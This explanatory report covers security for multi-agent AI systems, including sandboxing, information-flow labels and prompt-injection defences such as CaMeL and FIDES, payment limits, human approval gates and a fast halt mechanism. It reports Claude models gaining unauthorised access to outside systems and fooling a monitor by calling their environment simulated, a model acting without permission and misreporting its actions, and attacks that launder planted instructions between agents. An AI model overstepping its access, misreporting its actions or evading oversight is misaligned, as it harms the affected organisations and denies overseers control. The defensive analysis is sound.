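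Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so they had no network barrier to break. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

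A missing boundary can also go unnoticed for months. Anthropic initially reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents. The fourth happened in January 2026 but was not discovered until August, because the first search had missed a set of runs with internet access. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Anthropic has since hardened its test environments, expanded its monitoring and set requirements for outside partners who run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. But in Anthropic's trials, new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the most serious incident, because they accepted the model's statement that its environment was simulated.

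Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The testers had given the model internet access as part of the test, so better isolation would not have been a fix.

### Child agents that inherit no trust

A simple test at start-up could catch an open connection like the one in Anthropic's exercises. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes an open-source agent system with such a test. Each time the system starts, the agent's process tries several actions that its sandbox should block, such as writing a file on the host or contacting an unauthorised address. If any attempt succeeds, the system will not run.

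Parallax separates the agent from its tools. The agent's process can contact only its model and a trusted program called the engine, and it can't open a file or run a command itself. The agent proposes an action, and the engine decides whether to carry it out. The engine applies fixed rules first, then a pattern matcher and a small classifier. It sends some cases to a second language model, which sees only the proposed action, not the conversation, and it sends a few to a person.

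The main agent can delegate work to child agents, each running in its own sandboxed process. A child receives a description of its task and returns a result. It cannot see its parent's memory, contact other children, start children of its own or load tools it was not assigned. Blocking access to the parent's memory avoids the unrestricted memory inheritance found in OpenClaw. The engine checks a child's actions as strictly as the parent's, so a child does not inherit trust from its parent.

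To evaluate the engine, Fokou assumed that the agent was already compromised and fed 280 harmful and 50 legitimate actions directly to the engine. Three models had refused every harmful request in earlier trials, so including a model would have tested the model instead of the engine.

| Configuration | Harmful actions blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
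| Maximum security | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 |

The engine blocked all 25 attacks in the multi-agent category in both configurations. The first version of the rules did worse, but Fokou used the tests to find gaps and added rules to close them before reporting the results above. The results therefore show that the rules fit these 280 cases, and new attacks would probably get through more often. The tests also bypassed the agents' processes, so they don't show whether a compromised child could escape its sandbox.

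Parallax's engine checks the command that starts a script but doesn't read the script, so a compromised agent could write harmful code and then ask to run it. The engine is also the only trusted part, so a flaw in it would expose the whole system. Parallax takes power away from every agent and concentrates it in the engine. This is worthwhile if the engine is simpler than an agent and doesn't follow instructions in the text it handles, but the second language model makes that less certain for the cases it decides.

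### What gets through in the purchasing department

Suppose the company gives each of its six agents a sandbox as good as Airlock's. The payment agent can read the supplier notes, exchange messages with the orchestrator and reach the bank, with a supervisor holding the bank key. The orchestrator needs even less, only its model and channels to the five workers. This is what the sandboxes would do if an attacker took over one of the agents:

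| Compromised agent | What it tries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment agent | Send the bank key to the attacker | Blocked, since it never sees the key |
| Payment agent | Read the company's mail | Blocked |
| Payment agent | Pay the attacker through the bank | Allowed |
| Orchestrator | Change the accounts directly | Blocked |
| Orchestrator | Contact the attacker's server | Blocked |
| Orchestrator | Order a payment for an invented invoice | Allowed |
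| Orchestrator | Hide a warning from the checker | Allowed |
| Mail reader | Put a false account number in the notes | Allowed |

The sandbox considerably limits what an attacker can do with the payment agent. An attacker who stole the key could use the account from anywhere at any time, while one who hijacks the agent can act only through its supervisor, which logs every connection and can cut it off. But the allowlist permits connections to the bank's address without restricting who may receive money. A transfer to a thief uses the same address and key as a transfer to a supplier, so stopping it requires a limit on the payment itself.

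Sandboxing the orchestrator achieves much less. Suppose the hijacked orchestrator asks the mail reader to add a new supplier to the notes, the drafter to write a purchase order and the ledger agent to record an invoice. It then tells the payment agent to pay. The checker approves the payment because the amount matches the order and the account number matches the notes. None of the six sandboxes would block any of this, because every message went through an approved channel and each worker used only its own permissions.

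Parallax's engine could easily let this through too, because it evaluates each action separately and a payment to a listed supplier looks ordinary. A rule that required a person to review every new recipient would catch the payment, but it would work just as well without a sandbox around the orchestrator.

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* describes the same limit for data leaks. A rule about connections can keep an agent from reaching an unapproved destination, but it can't stop the agent from sending too much information to an approved one. The paper's reference design gives each agent a "sidecar", a separate program that intercepts every message and outside request. The sidecar follows policies that the agents cannot change, and it can let a message through, remove part of it, block it or ask the user.

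A sidecar next to the payment agent could apply information-flow control to the account numbers the agent receives, if the sidecar had information about their source. It would still depend on the sandbox, because an agent that could open its own connection could send messages that bypass the sidecar.

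## How can enforced information-flow rules protect an agent that sees everything?

A sandbox controls which connections an agent can use, but not what data travels over them. Information-flow control (IFC) tracks the data itself with labels that move with it. This is fairly easy for an agent that reads one or two sources. An orchestrator reads almost everything, so it soon collects every label in the system, and the IFC rules then block much of its work.

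### Labels and how they combine

The theory comes from Denning's 1976 paper, *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Denning pointed out that access controls determine who may open a file but not where its contents go afterwards. Parisel objects to relying on least privilege alone for much the same reason.

For the purchasing department, it is enough to label data as secret or public and as trusted or untrusted. That gives four labels:

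| Label | Example | Where it may go |
|---|---|---|
| Public, trusted | The company's delivery address | Anywhere |
| Secret, trusted | The bank balance | Only where secrets are allowed |
| Public, untrusted | A supplier's email | Only where untrusted data is allowed |
| Secret, untrusted | A summary of the email and the balance | Only where both are allowed |

Data may move to a place with a more restrictive label but never to one with a less restrictive label. When an agent combines several inputs, the result gets their join, the least restrictive label that covers them all. It is secret if any input is secret, and untrusted if any input is untrusted:

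(secret, trusted) ⊔ (public, untrusted) = (secret, untrusted)

A set of labels in which every pair has a join like this is called a lattice. Denning showed that if every step obeys the flow rule, any sequence of steps does too. The system can therefore check one operation at a time, no matter how many agents pass the data along.

Real systems often replace the label "secret" with a list of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one file and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

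Labels help only if the agents can't remove them. Under discretionary control, the owner of a file decides who may read it, and a reader can often copy it into a new file with looser permissions. Under mandatory control, the copy keeps the original's label, and whoever handles the data can't change that label.

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested an existing defence whose prompt told an agent to check identities and obtain consent before sharing personal data. The agent leaked 1.9–3.0% of the protected items under the attacks the defence was built to resist, and 43.8–75.6% under three new ones. In one of the new attacks, the attacker asked the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, and the agent didn't treat this as a request for information.

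The researchers then put the check in a program outside the model that intercepts every attempt to write or share. Leaks fell to 0–3.3% across all tests. The agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best older defence. None of the tests included prompt injection, which the researchers left to other defences.

### From a supplier's email to a blocked payment

Suppose the purchasing department adopts the four labels, and the bank's interface accepts a transfer only if the amount and the recipient's account number are both trusted. Suppose too that the ledger agent works only from the company's own records. The fraud described earlier would then go like this:

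| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| An email arrives with a new account number for a regular supplier | Public, untrusted |
| The mail reader extracts the number | Public, untrusted |
| The mail reader saves it in the supplier notes | Public, untrusted, for that entry |
| Two weeks later, the ledger agent reports the amount due | Secret, trusted |
| The payment agent combines the amount with the account number | Secret, untrusted |
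| The payment agent requests the transfer | Blocked, because the account number is untrusted |

The checker read the same entry, so its verdict is also untrusted and its approval makes no difference. The rule doesn't depend on anyone recognising the fraud or finding an injected instruction, so it works equally well if the email contains only a false statement.

This depends on how the company stores its labels. The notes file has to keep them for two weeks, across many agent sessions. Each entry also needs its own label, because if the whole file shared one, a single email would make every supplier's details untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this choice labelling granularity and describes it as an open problem for language models, which receive text from many sources as a single stream.

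The rule also blocks legitimate changes. If the supplier really has changed banks, the new account number arrives by the same route with the same label, so the company needs a controlled way to mark a verified number as trusted.

The payment agent's context creates a further problem, because a language model can use anything in its context (all the text it has received so far) when it writes its next output. A simple tracker therefore has to label every output with the join of all the labels in the context. Once the payment agent has read one untrusted number, its next payment is labelled untrusted, even if it is legitimate. Most work on agent designs tries to prevent this.

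### CaMeL writes the plan before reading the data

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. A privileged model decides which tools to use but never reads untrusted data, and a quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues turned this into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how CaMeL handles a request:

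1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model to extract it.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
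5. Before each tool call, policies written as code check the tags and allow or deny the call.

The plan for paying an emailed invoice might be to fetch the message, ask the quarantined model for the amount and account number, and pass both to the bank. Planted text in the invoice can change the account number that the quarantined model returns, but it can't add a step that emails the accounts to a stranger, because the privileged model finished the plan before any model read the invoice.

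*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can influence which branch of the plan runs but can't create a new branch. The guarantee doesn't cover the values that go through the plan, so the agent would still send a payment to a false account number. Preventing that requires the tags and a policy on payments.

CaMeL is very secure in tests, but it completes far fewer tasks. Most measurements use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging, plus planted attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw's own system completed 59 and let four attacks through.

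Other measurements point the same way:

- *Agent-Sentry* (2026) found that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks and completed 31% of tasks. Each run took 26.6 seconds, compared with 4.3 for Agent-Sentry.
- *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) measured 37.5% of banking tasks completed with CaMeL's policies on. Completion was about twice as high with the policies off, but some attacks then succeeded.
- *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task.

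All four papers propose alternatives to CaMeL, so their tests may understate its performance, but they all report that it has a high cost.

*The LLMbda Calculus* also describes a gap in the guarantee. When a plan fails, the privileged model writes a new one using the error messages, which can depend on untrusted data. This loop runs outside the interpreter's checks. CaMeL censors the messages to reduce the risk, but no proof covers that step.

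### FIDES hides data behind variables

A plan written in advance doesn't suit a request such as "deal with whatever this supplier needs", because the right steps depend on the supplier's message. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the model plan as it goes. FIDES keeps one label for the model's context and separate labels for each tool result.

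If a result is no more restricted than the context, the model receives it as usual. Otherwise, FIDES stores the result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can still use that name in a tool call, for example to forward an email it has not read, and FIDES fills in the contents just before the tool runs.

The planning model can also use a quarantined model to summarise a variable or extract something from it. The output goes into a new variable with the same label. If the planning model has to read the contents itself, it can open the variable, but its context then takes on the variable's label and it loses access to many tools.

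As a compromise for simple decisions, FIDES lets the planner require the quarantined model to answer yes or no, or to choose from a short list. A policy can then let that answer influence an important action. One yes-or-no answer carries a single bit, which is too little for an injected instruction. But twenty such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so a company would also need to limit the number of questions. Costa and colleagues didn't use these restricted answers in their main experiments, because few of the benchmark's tasks needed them.

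The system enforces two main policies. An important action such as a payment requires a trusted context, and a message may contain only data that all its recipients are allowed to read. The formal guarantee is explicit secrecy, which means secret data can't flow directly to a place outsiders can observe. This guarantee doesn't cover what outsiders could infer from the agent's choice of tools.

These are the shares of AgentDojo tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

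| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, policies enforced | FIDES, policies enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without policies and none against either agent with them. Hiding data recovered a good part of the lost work, except in travel tasks, where GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

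The perfect security score depends on labeling every field that an attack uses as untrusted. The researchers could do this because they chose the labels by checking which fields the benchmark's attacks used. A company has to choose its labels without knowing which fields future attacks will use.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, argues that such comparisons exaggerate the drawbacks of labels, because the secured agent must finish its tasks without human help while the ordinary agent acts without the approvals it would need in practice. The researchers therefore counted approvals. In completed AgentDojo tasks with o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every important action needed an average of 48.2 approvals per benchmark run. Adding labels cut this to 32.4, and FIDES cut it to 18.8.

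Their own agent, Prudentia, receives the labels and policies as part of its instructions, so it can look for a plan that doesn't break them. It finished 59% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the ordinary agent. The researchers assumed that a person would catch every attack they were shown, which real reviewers won't always do.

### Exact tracking and estimated influence

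CaMeL and FIDES give a model's output the labels of all its inputs, because any input may have affected it. If the mail reader reads a hundred emails and writes one sentence, the sentence gets the labels of all hundred. This catches every direct flow from correctly labelled data, but also restricts a lot of harmless text.

One way to relax this is to find out which inputs mattered. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for a small set of messages sufficient to produce a similar answer, then has the model write the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer can carry a less restrictive label because the model didn't receive the other messages when writing it, although the omitted messages could still have affected which ones the method kept.

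*GIF* (2026) goes further and estimates how strongly each labelled token influenced the output. An agent often needs untrusted data to do its job, so a strong influence may be harmless. A language model therefore judges whether to allow the action, which brings back the risk that an attacker could fool the decision-maker.

NeuroTaint, from Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, looks for flows in an agent's logs after the run. It works in stages:

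1. It builds a graph of what the agent read, stored and later retrieved, including material from earlier sessions.
2. For each sensitive action, it compares the meaning of the action's content with the untrusted sources, so it can find text that the agent has reworded.
3. If no content matches, it removes or changes the suspected source and estimates whether the agent would still have taken the action.

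On a benchmark of 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928 and FIDES 0.522. The researchers built the benchmark to include the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint is designed to find. FIDES also flags any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool, which lowers its score on harmless cases but is a reasonable choice for a system that has to block attacks. In the purchasing department, NeuroTaint might trace the payment to an email from two weeks earlier, but only after the payment had been made.

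PACE (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call just before it runs. It freezes the exact arguments, records where they came from, and compares the call's effects with what the user's authenticated request allows. The agent doesn't need a fixed plan. If untrusted or protected data could reach an unsafe action, PACE tries to cut the path, often by blocking the call.

The timing of a check matters because one done at installation can miss an attack. Two email add-ons could have identical code, but the written instructions in one could tell the model to copy a password into each message. The difference only becomes visible in the message the agent is about to send.

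In tests on eight benchmarks with three model families, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. PACE lowered the agents' task completion rate by at most three percentage points compared with no defence, a much smaller drop than in the CaMeL and FIDES tests.

However, the version of PACE in these tests lacked the full guarantee. It could restore a call that the path check had blocked, and it could repair a call and send it without rechecking it. PACE also searches for protected values in a fixed set of encodings, so it can miss values that have been paraphrased, translated or split into fragments. An attacker that adapted to the defence failed on all 30 targets, but a sample that small can't rule out a true success rate of about 10%.

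### Why the orchestrator collects every label

Suppose the purchasing department's orchestrator reads a supplier's request from the mail reader and a bank balance from the ledger agent. The request is untrusted and the balance is secret, so the orchestrator's context is now both untrusted and secret. It can no longer order a payment, because that requires a trusted context, or send anything to a supplier, because the message might contain the balance.

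Label creep is the gradual spread of restrictive labels until they block much useful work. It affects any agent that keeps a memory. A worker picks up labels only from its own sources, but an orchestrator picks them up from all its workers, so the rules allow it to do less as it coordinates more.

The best remedy is to give the orchestrator references instead of contents. The mail reader could return a variable called "new account number", and the orchestrator could pass that name to the payment agent. The orchestrator never reads the number or any instruction hidden near it, so its label doesn't change. The number stays untrusted, so the bank's interface still blocks payments to that account.

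*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies this to whole agents. A sub-agent reads untrusted material and returns a labelled value that the main agent can pass on without opening. Unlike CaMeL's quarantined model, which has no tools, this sub-agent can still use some of its tools after reading, because its label limits what they may do. The mail reader could open a suspicious email and then search the archive for similar ones, but it could not pay anyone.

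Data must keep its label when one agent passes it to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

The database agent and the orchestrator both kept to their plans, because neither agent's privileged model read the planted text. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its instructions for the notification agent. The notification agent read those instructions, including the planted text, as its user's request and added a step that sent the data to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data became trusted by moving from one agent to another.

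Multi-CaMeL gives agents two separate channels. Instructions travel as text that the receiving agent's privileged model may read, and data travels as references whose contents the model may not read. On average across the tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. CaMeL on each agent also stopped the OMNI-LEAK attack in all five trials. The benchmark's attacks therefore rarely exploited the gap between agents, but an attacker who targeted it could succeed more often. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks than the alternatives, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

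References work only when the orchestrator can choose the next step without reading the data. By Costa and colleagues' classification, the next step depends on the data in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, 43% of its messaging tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. When the next step does depend on the data, the orchestrator has to get restricted answers about the data, ask a person for help, or read the data itself.

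### How much a better layout can help

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different arrangement of agents could reduce label creep. In its simulation, which used no language models, 5 to 20 agents made tool calls and passed the results to one another.

Each task was a random set of tool calls, usually 20, in which some calls needed the results of others. A few calls were sensitive, and any agent that made one received a "high" label. The label then spread to any agent that received or relayed that agent's information. Once an agent had a label, nothing in the simulation could remove it.

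The researchers measured utility loss as the share of tool calls that introduced the high label or took place under it. They compared ten topologies: a mesh, a star, a ring, a hierarchy, five random networks, and an ideal layout that linked only those agents that needed each other's results. "Excess loss" is the loss beyond that of the ideal layout. In the star and the hierarchy, extra agents without tools relayed the messages.

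The comparison below covers the main layouts with five tool-using agents and four sensitive calls. The link counts follow from how the researchers defined each layout.

| Topology | Excess loss | Links with 5 agents | Links with 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh | About 0 points | 10 | 190 |
| Ring | About 3 points | 5 | 20 |
| Hierarchy | About 4 points | 7 | 22 |
| Star | About 5 points | 5 | 20 |

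The star did worst because every result went through its hub. After relaying one sensitive result, the hub carried the high label and could pass that label to agents that didn't need the result. In a mesh, the result went straight to the agent that needed it.

Across the nine fixed layouts, those with higher density (the share of possible links that exist) almost always lost less utility, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between density and utility loss. Layouts with longer average paths between agents tended to lose more, with a rank correlation of up to 0.87. Rank correlations don't measure the size of these differences. The difference between the star and the ideal layout was only about five points.

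The number of agents and the placement of tools mattered too:

- **Longer tasks:** As tasks grew from 4 to 20 calls with one sensitive call, the layouts with missing links fell further behind the ideal one.
- **More agents:** Going from 5 to 20 agents reduced the total loss, because each agent's separate context kept labels from spreading. The excess loss mostly grew in the star, ring and hierarchy.
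- **Grouped tools:** Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the total loss in every layout, although it also concentrates power in those agents. The excess loss rose, because the ideal layout benefited most.

The drawback of a mesh is that someone has to monitor all those links. Gregory and colleagues suggest a random network as a compromise, and mention one type that needs 70% fewer links than a mesh on average. But the five-agent example of that type that beat the ring happened to have seven of the ten possible links, only 30% fewer than a mesh.

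No layout removed the problem, because even in the ideal one, a tool call that needs a sensitive result inherits that result's label, however directly the result arrives. The simulation also counts every call under a high label as a loss, although a real policy would allow many of them, and it has not been compared with real agents.

The most important assumption for an orchestrator is that a hub takes on the label of everything it relays. A hub that handles only references to the data would not take on those labels, so the purchasing department could avoid much of the star's extra loss without replacing its five links with fifteen.

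### Who may remove a label

Because labels only accumulate, every practical system needs a way to relax them. Declassification lets the system release secret data, and endorsement lets it treat untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. Whoever controls these steps can undo the protection, so the agents that handle the data shouldn't control them.

*Agent libOS* (2026) draws on older research that asks what someone may release, who may release it, where and when. For a supplier's new bank details, a sensible answer would be:

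- **What:** one account number for one supplier, and nothing else in the email.
- **Who:** a named employee who has called the supplier on the number in the signed contract.
- **Where:** a form that none of the agents can fill in.
- **When:** before the first payment to the new account.

Agent libOS enforces similar limits in software. Each permission to release data works once, for one sender, one destination and one exact payload.

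Prudentia lets its user endorse the contents of a variable when the agent opens it. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. Kolluri and colleagues left out a similar option for declassification because whether private data should be released usually depends on the situation. They preferred to ask the user about each release.

Endorsing a whole email is convenient but risky, because everything in it becomes trusted, including any hidden instruction that the person endorsing it didn't see. The same could happen with bug reports in the coding assistant that IBM researchers attacked. Endorsing only a single account number avoids this risk.

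Some systems give a language model a limited role in these decisions. Shim and colleagues' interceptor calls a separate model that receives only the protected records and the proposed output, so an attacker can't influence it through the conversation. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a model can point to evidence for releasing data but can't authorise the release. *APPA* (2026) sets a limit in advance on how far a classifier may relax a label. The last two approaches are safer for payments because a mistaken or manipulated model can't approve a payment by itself.

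### Harm that labels don't stop

Information can leak even when no labelled data moves. Denning gives the example of a program that sets b to zero only if a is zero. Anyone who can read b may learn something about a, even though the program never copies a into b. Similarly, if the purchasing department orders extra stock only when its bank balance is high, a supplier can learn about the balance from an order that doesn't mention it.

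FIDES doesn't prevent these implicit flows. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee but judged that it would block too much useful work. *SPA* (2026) checks for implicit flows before a plan runs by giving every step inside an "if" the label of the condition, a technique from the 1970s. The extra stock order would then count as secret, so the system would block it from being sent to the supplier.

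Some leaks are harder to catch. In one of the attacks by Shim and colleagues, the attacker gives an agent a list of real and invented personal records and asks it to clean up the list. The agent reveals which records are real by refusing to delete them. Information can also leak through covert channels, which are side effects such as timing or the load on a computer. Neither Denning's model nor the guarantees of FIDES cover these channels.

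Labels can also be wrong. In their tests, Costa and colleagues assumed that an email's sender and recipients were its permitted readers, but the sender may have shared it more widely. FIDES and Prudentia both treat tool descriptions as trusted, so anything an attacker writes in one is labelled trusted. Even when the labels are correct, the software that carries them can have bugs. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports unexpected behaviour in how CaMeL's interpreter passes labels on.

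Other attacks stay within the permitted flows. An attacker can write an email that instructs FIDES's quarantined model to return an empty summary, and the agent will send that summary to the user's manager as planned. This breaks no rule, because the policy allows untrusted text in a message body.

These designs assume the planning model is trustworthy, which is their most serious gap for a high-influence agent. They stop outsiders from hijacking the model through the data it reads, but they do little if it misbehaves without an attacker. If an orchestrator has read no untrusted data, the rules treat its output as trusted even when it invents an invoice, so it could order a payment to any account on the approved list.

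A dishonest orchestrator might also leak secrets. Kolluri and colleagues allow an agent to send data if either the decision was made in a trusted context or the recipients are allowed to read the data. A dishonest orchestrator would meet the first condition. A company can prevent this by always requiring the second condition, though this blocks some legitimate messages. But labels can't distinguish the first payment of a real invoice from a duplicate, since both go to the right supplier, for the right amount, based on trusted data.

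## Which actions should a high-influence agent not take alone?

A compromised orchestrator could order a real invoice to be paid twice without leaving its sandbox or breaking a labelling rule. Autonomy limits reduce the damage in such cases. A spending limit, for example, applies to every payment, legitimate or not, so it works even when nobody has noticed the compromise.

Reid and colleagues suggest that automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, while a person should review those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or uncertain. For a high-influence agent, it makes sense to add any action that would extend its influence or loosen its controls. In the purchasing department, no agent should be able to do any of the following alone:

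- pay an account that is new or whose details have changed
- exceed or change a payment limit
- give itself or another agent new permissions
- start more than a fixed number of agents
- resume work after a halt

A second agent could give some of these approvals, provided it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

### Where each limit belongs

| Limit | What it bounds | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
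| Approval gate | Single actions too serious to leave to an agent, such as paying a new account | The bank's interface, which waits for a person's approval from outside the agent system |
| Cap per payment | The size of one bad payment | The bank's interface |
| Cumulative budget | The total that can leave the account in a day | One counter for the account, covering every agent that can pay |
| Rate limit | How quickly bad payments or messages can follow one another | The supervisor that relays the agent's requests |
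| Cap on creating agents | How many agents a compromised orchestrator can put to work | The platform that starts agents |
| Expiring permission | How long a forgotten or misused permission keeps working | The service that receives the request, at every use |
| Circuit breaker | How long unusual activity can continue before an automatic slowdown or stop | A monitor outside the agents, acting through their supervisors |
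| Halt | What an agent can do after someone orders it to stop | The servers that run the model and the services that carry out its actions |

An agent's habit of asking before it acts is not a substitute for an approval gate. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release in 2026, partly because it would push ahead with a task without asking the user for permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had regressed on this from its predecessor. Had it been released, a company that relied on the older model's habit of asking could have lost that protection in a routine upgrade.

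The timing of a check matters too. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a procurement agent may spend up to $20,000. During several days of negotiation, its owner notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Reid and colleagues cite a general rule from the 2026 list of risks for agentic applications by OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. Under that rule, an agent's authority is checked again at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay, a retry or a change of context.

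Permissions can also outlive the agent that granted them. If someone shuts down an orchestrator, the agents it started may keep running unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend that the orchestrator pass the shutdown signal to those agents, that every agent have a maximum lifespan, and that the platform cap the number of agents and their calls. A compromised orchestrator could withhold the signal, but it couldn't get around the lifespan or the caps if the platform enforces them.

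### The payment agent's maximum loss

Suppose the payment agent can send at most €5,000 per payment and ten payments an hour, and that it takes the company two hours to notice a problem and stop the agent. The most it can lose is:

€5,000 × 10 payments per hour × 2 hours = €100,000

The cap and the rate limit are both reasonable, but the total paid out depends on how quickly someone reacts. A cumulative budget of €20,000 a day would stop the agent for the day after four payments at the cap, even if nobody had reacted yet.

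| Time until the agent stops | Cap and rate limit only | With the daily budget |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | €25,000 | €20,000 |
| 2 hours | €100,000 | €20,000 |
| 1 day | €1,200,000 | €20,000 |
| 7 days | €8,400,000 | €140,000 |

These bounds don't need to be confirmed by experiment, as long as every payment passes through the counter and the counter works correctly. Several ordinary mistakes would break them. If the budget resets at midnight, an attacker can take €20,000 just before and another €20,000 just after. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this. If the rate limit resets on the clock hour, an attacker who starts at 10:59 can fit 30 payments into two hours and take €150,000 if there is no daily budget.

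The budget also has to apply to the bank account as a whole. If each payment agent had its own budget, an orchestrator that started five of them could spend €100,000 in a day. And the counter has to reserve the money before it releases a payment. Otherwise, two requests for €5,000 that arrive together could both be checked against a total of €15,000 spent, and both go through.

A low budget limits how much an attacker can steal, but it could also let them delay the company's real payments by using up the day's allowance. A person must approve a genuine invoice for €30,000, as well as any split of that invoice into smaller payments. Budgets are also much better at limiting harm from repeated actions than from a single disastrous one. One email can leak an entire customer list, so a limit of ten emails an hour would do little to protect it.

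### When a person has to approve

An approval gate's effectiveness depends on the quality of the review. Reid and colleagues describe several well-studied ways review deteriorates as volume grows. Reviewers trust automated output too much, repeated requests wear down their attention until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skill to judge the work. Reid and colleagues give no error rates for people who approve AI agents' actions, and rates from other workplaces might not transfer.

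An agent can propose more actions than a reviewer has time to check. If the payment agent proposes 60 payments a day and a proper check takes four minutes, checking them all takes four hours. A reviewer with one hour can check 15 properly or give all 60 a minute each. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait, how long the reviewer spends on each and how often the reviewer overrules the agent. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

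Sending fewer requests to the reviewer also helps. A payment may not need human review if it goes to a known account, is within the budget and is for an invoice that hasn't already been paid. Information-flow labels can also reduce the number of requests, as the FIDES tests showed.

Reid and colleagues also suggest that companies plant errors in the approval queue to find out what reviewers miss. A company might add one false payment a day, with the bank's interface set to discard it if the reviewer approves it. If the reviewer catches 30 of 40, the estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60–86%. They would also compare what reviewers catch under normal load and when they have enough time. A large gap would suggest overload, while a low score in both conditions would suggest that reviewers lack the information they need.

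That information often comes from the agent itself. In the purchasing fraud, the orchestrator could have accurately told the reviewer that the supplier was a regular one, the amount matched the order and the account number matched the notes. A careful reviewer who saw only this would probably approve. The problem is worse when the agent is dishonest, and GPT-6.1 Astra's other regression was that it wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had taken.

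A separate program should therefore build the approval screen from the bank request and the original records. For a supplier payment, the screen could show the account number, where it came from, when it first appeared and which account the company paid last time. A new number from a two-week-old email would then stand out. The approval should apply only to that exact request, so the agent can't change the recipient afterwards.

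In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect human checks of consequential decisions to remain necessary, but warn that a highly capable system might manipulate reviewers or generate more requests than people could realistically verify. A budget still applies when reviewers are manipulated or overwhelmed.

### Stopping an agent within 35 seconds

Someone has to be able to stop an agent that has clearly gone wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the Hugging Face break-in that the company shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. One of OpenAI's additional controls, Control Room, can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each job to shut itself down.

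Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains how it works:

1. Each job obtains an identifier from Control Room when it starts.
2. The job sends this identifier with every request for model output.
3. The server running the model checks with Control Room before it responds.
4. If a person or an automated monitor has stopped the job, every server refuses its requests, whichever model it asks for.

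OpenAI considered the code for research jobs a poor place for a critical safeguard because many teams write it and change it often, but requests to the models all go through a few central routes. The company also searches continually for servers that someone has started without the check. The 35-second delay comes from stored authorisations, which the servers need to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

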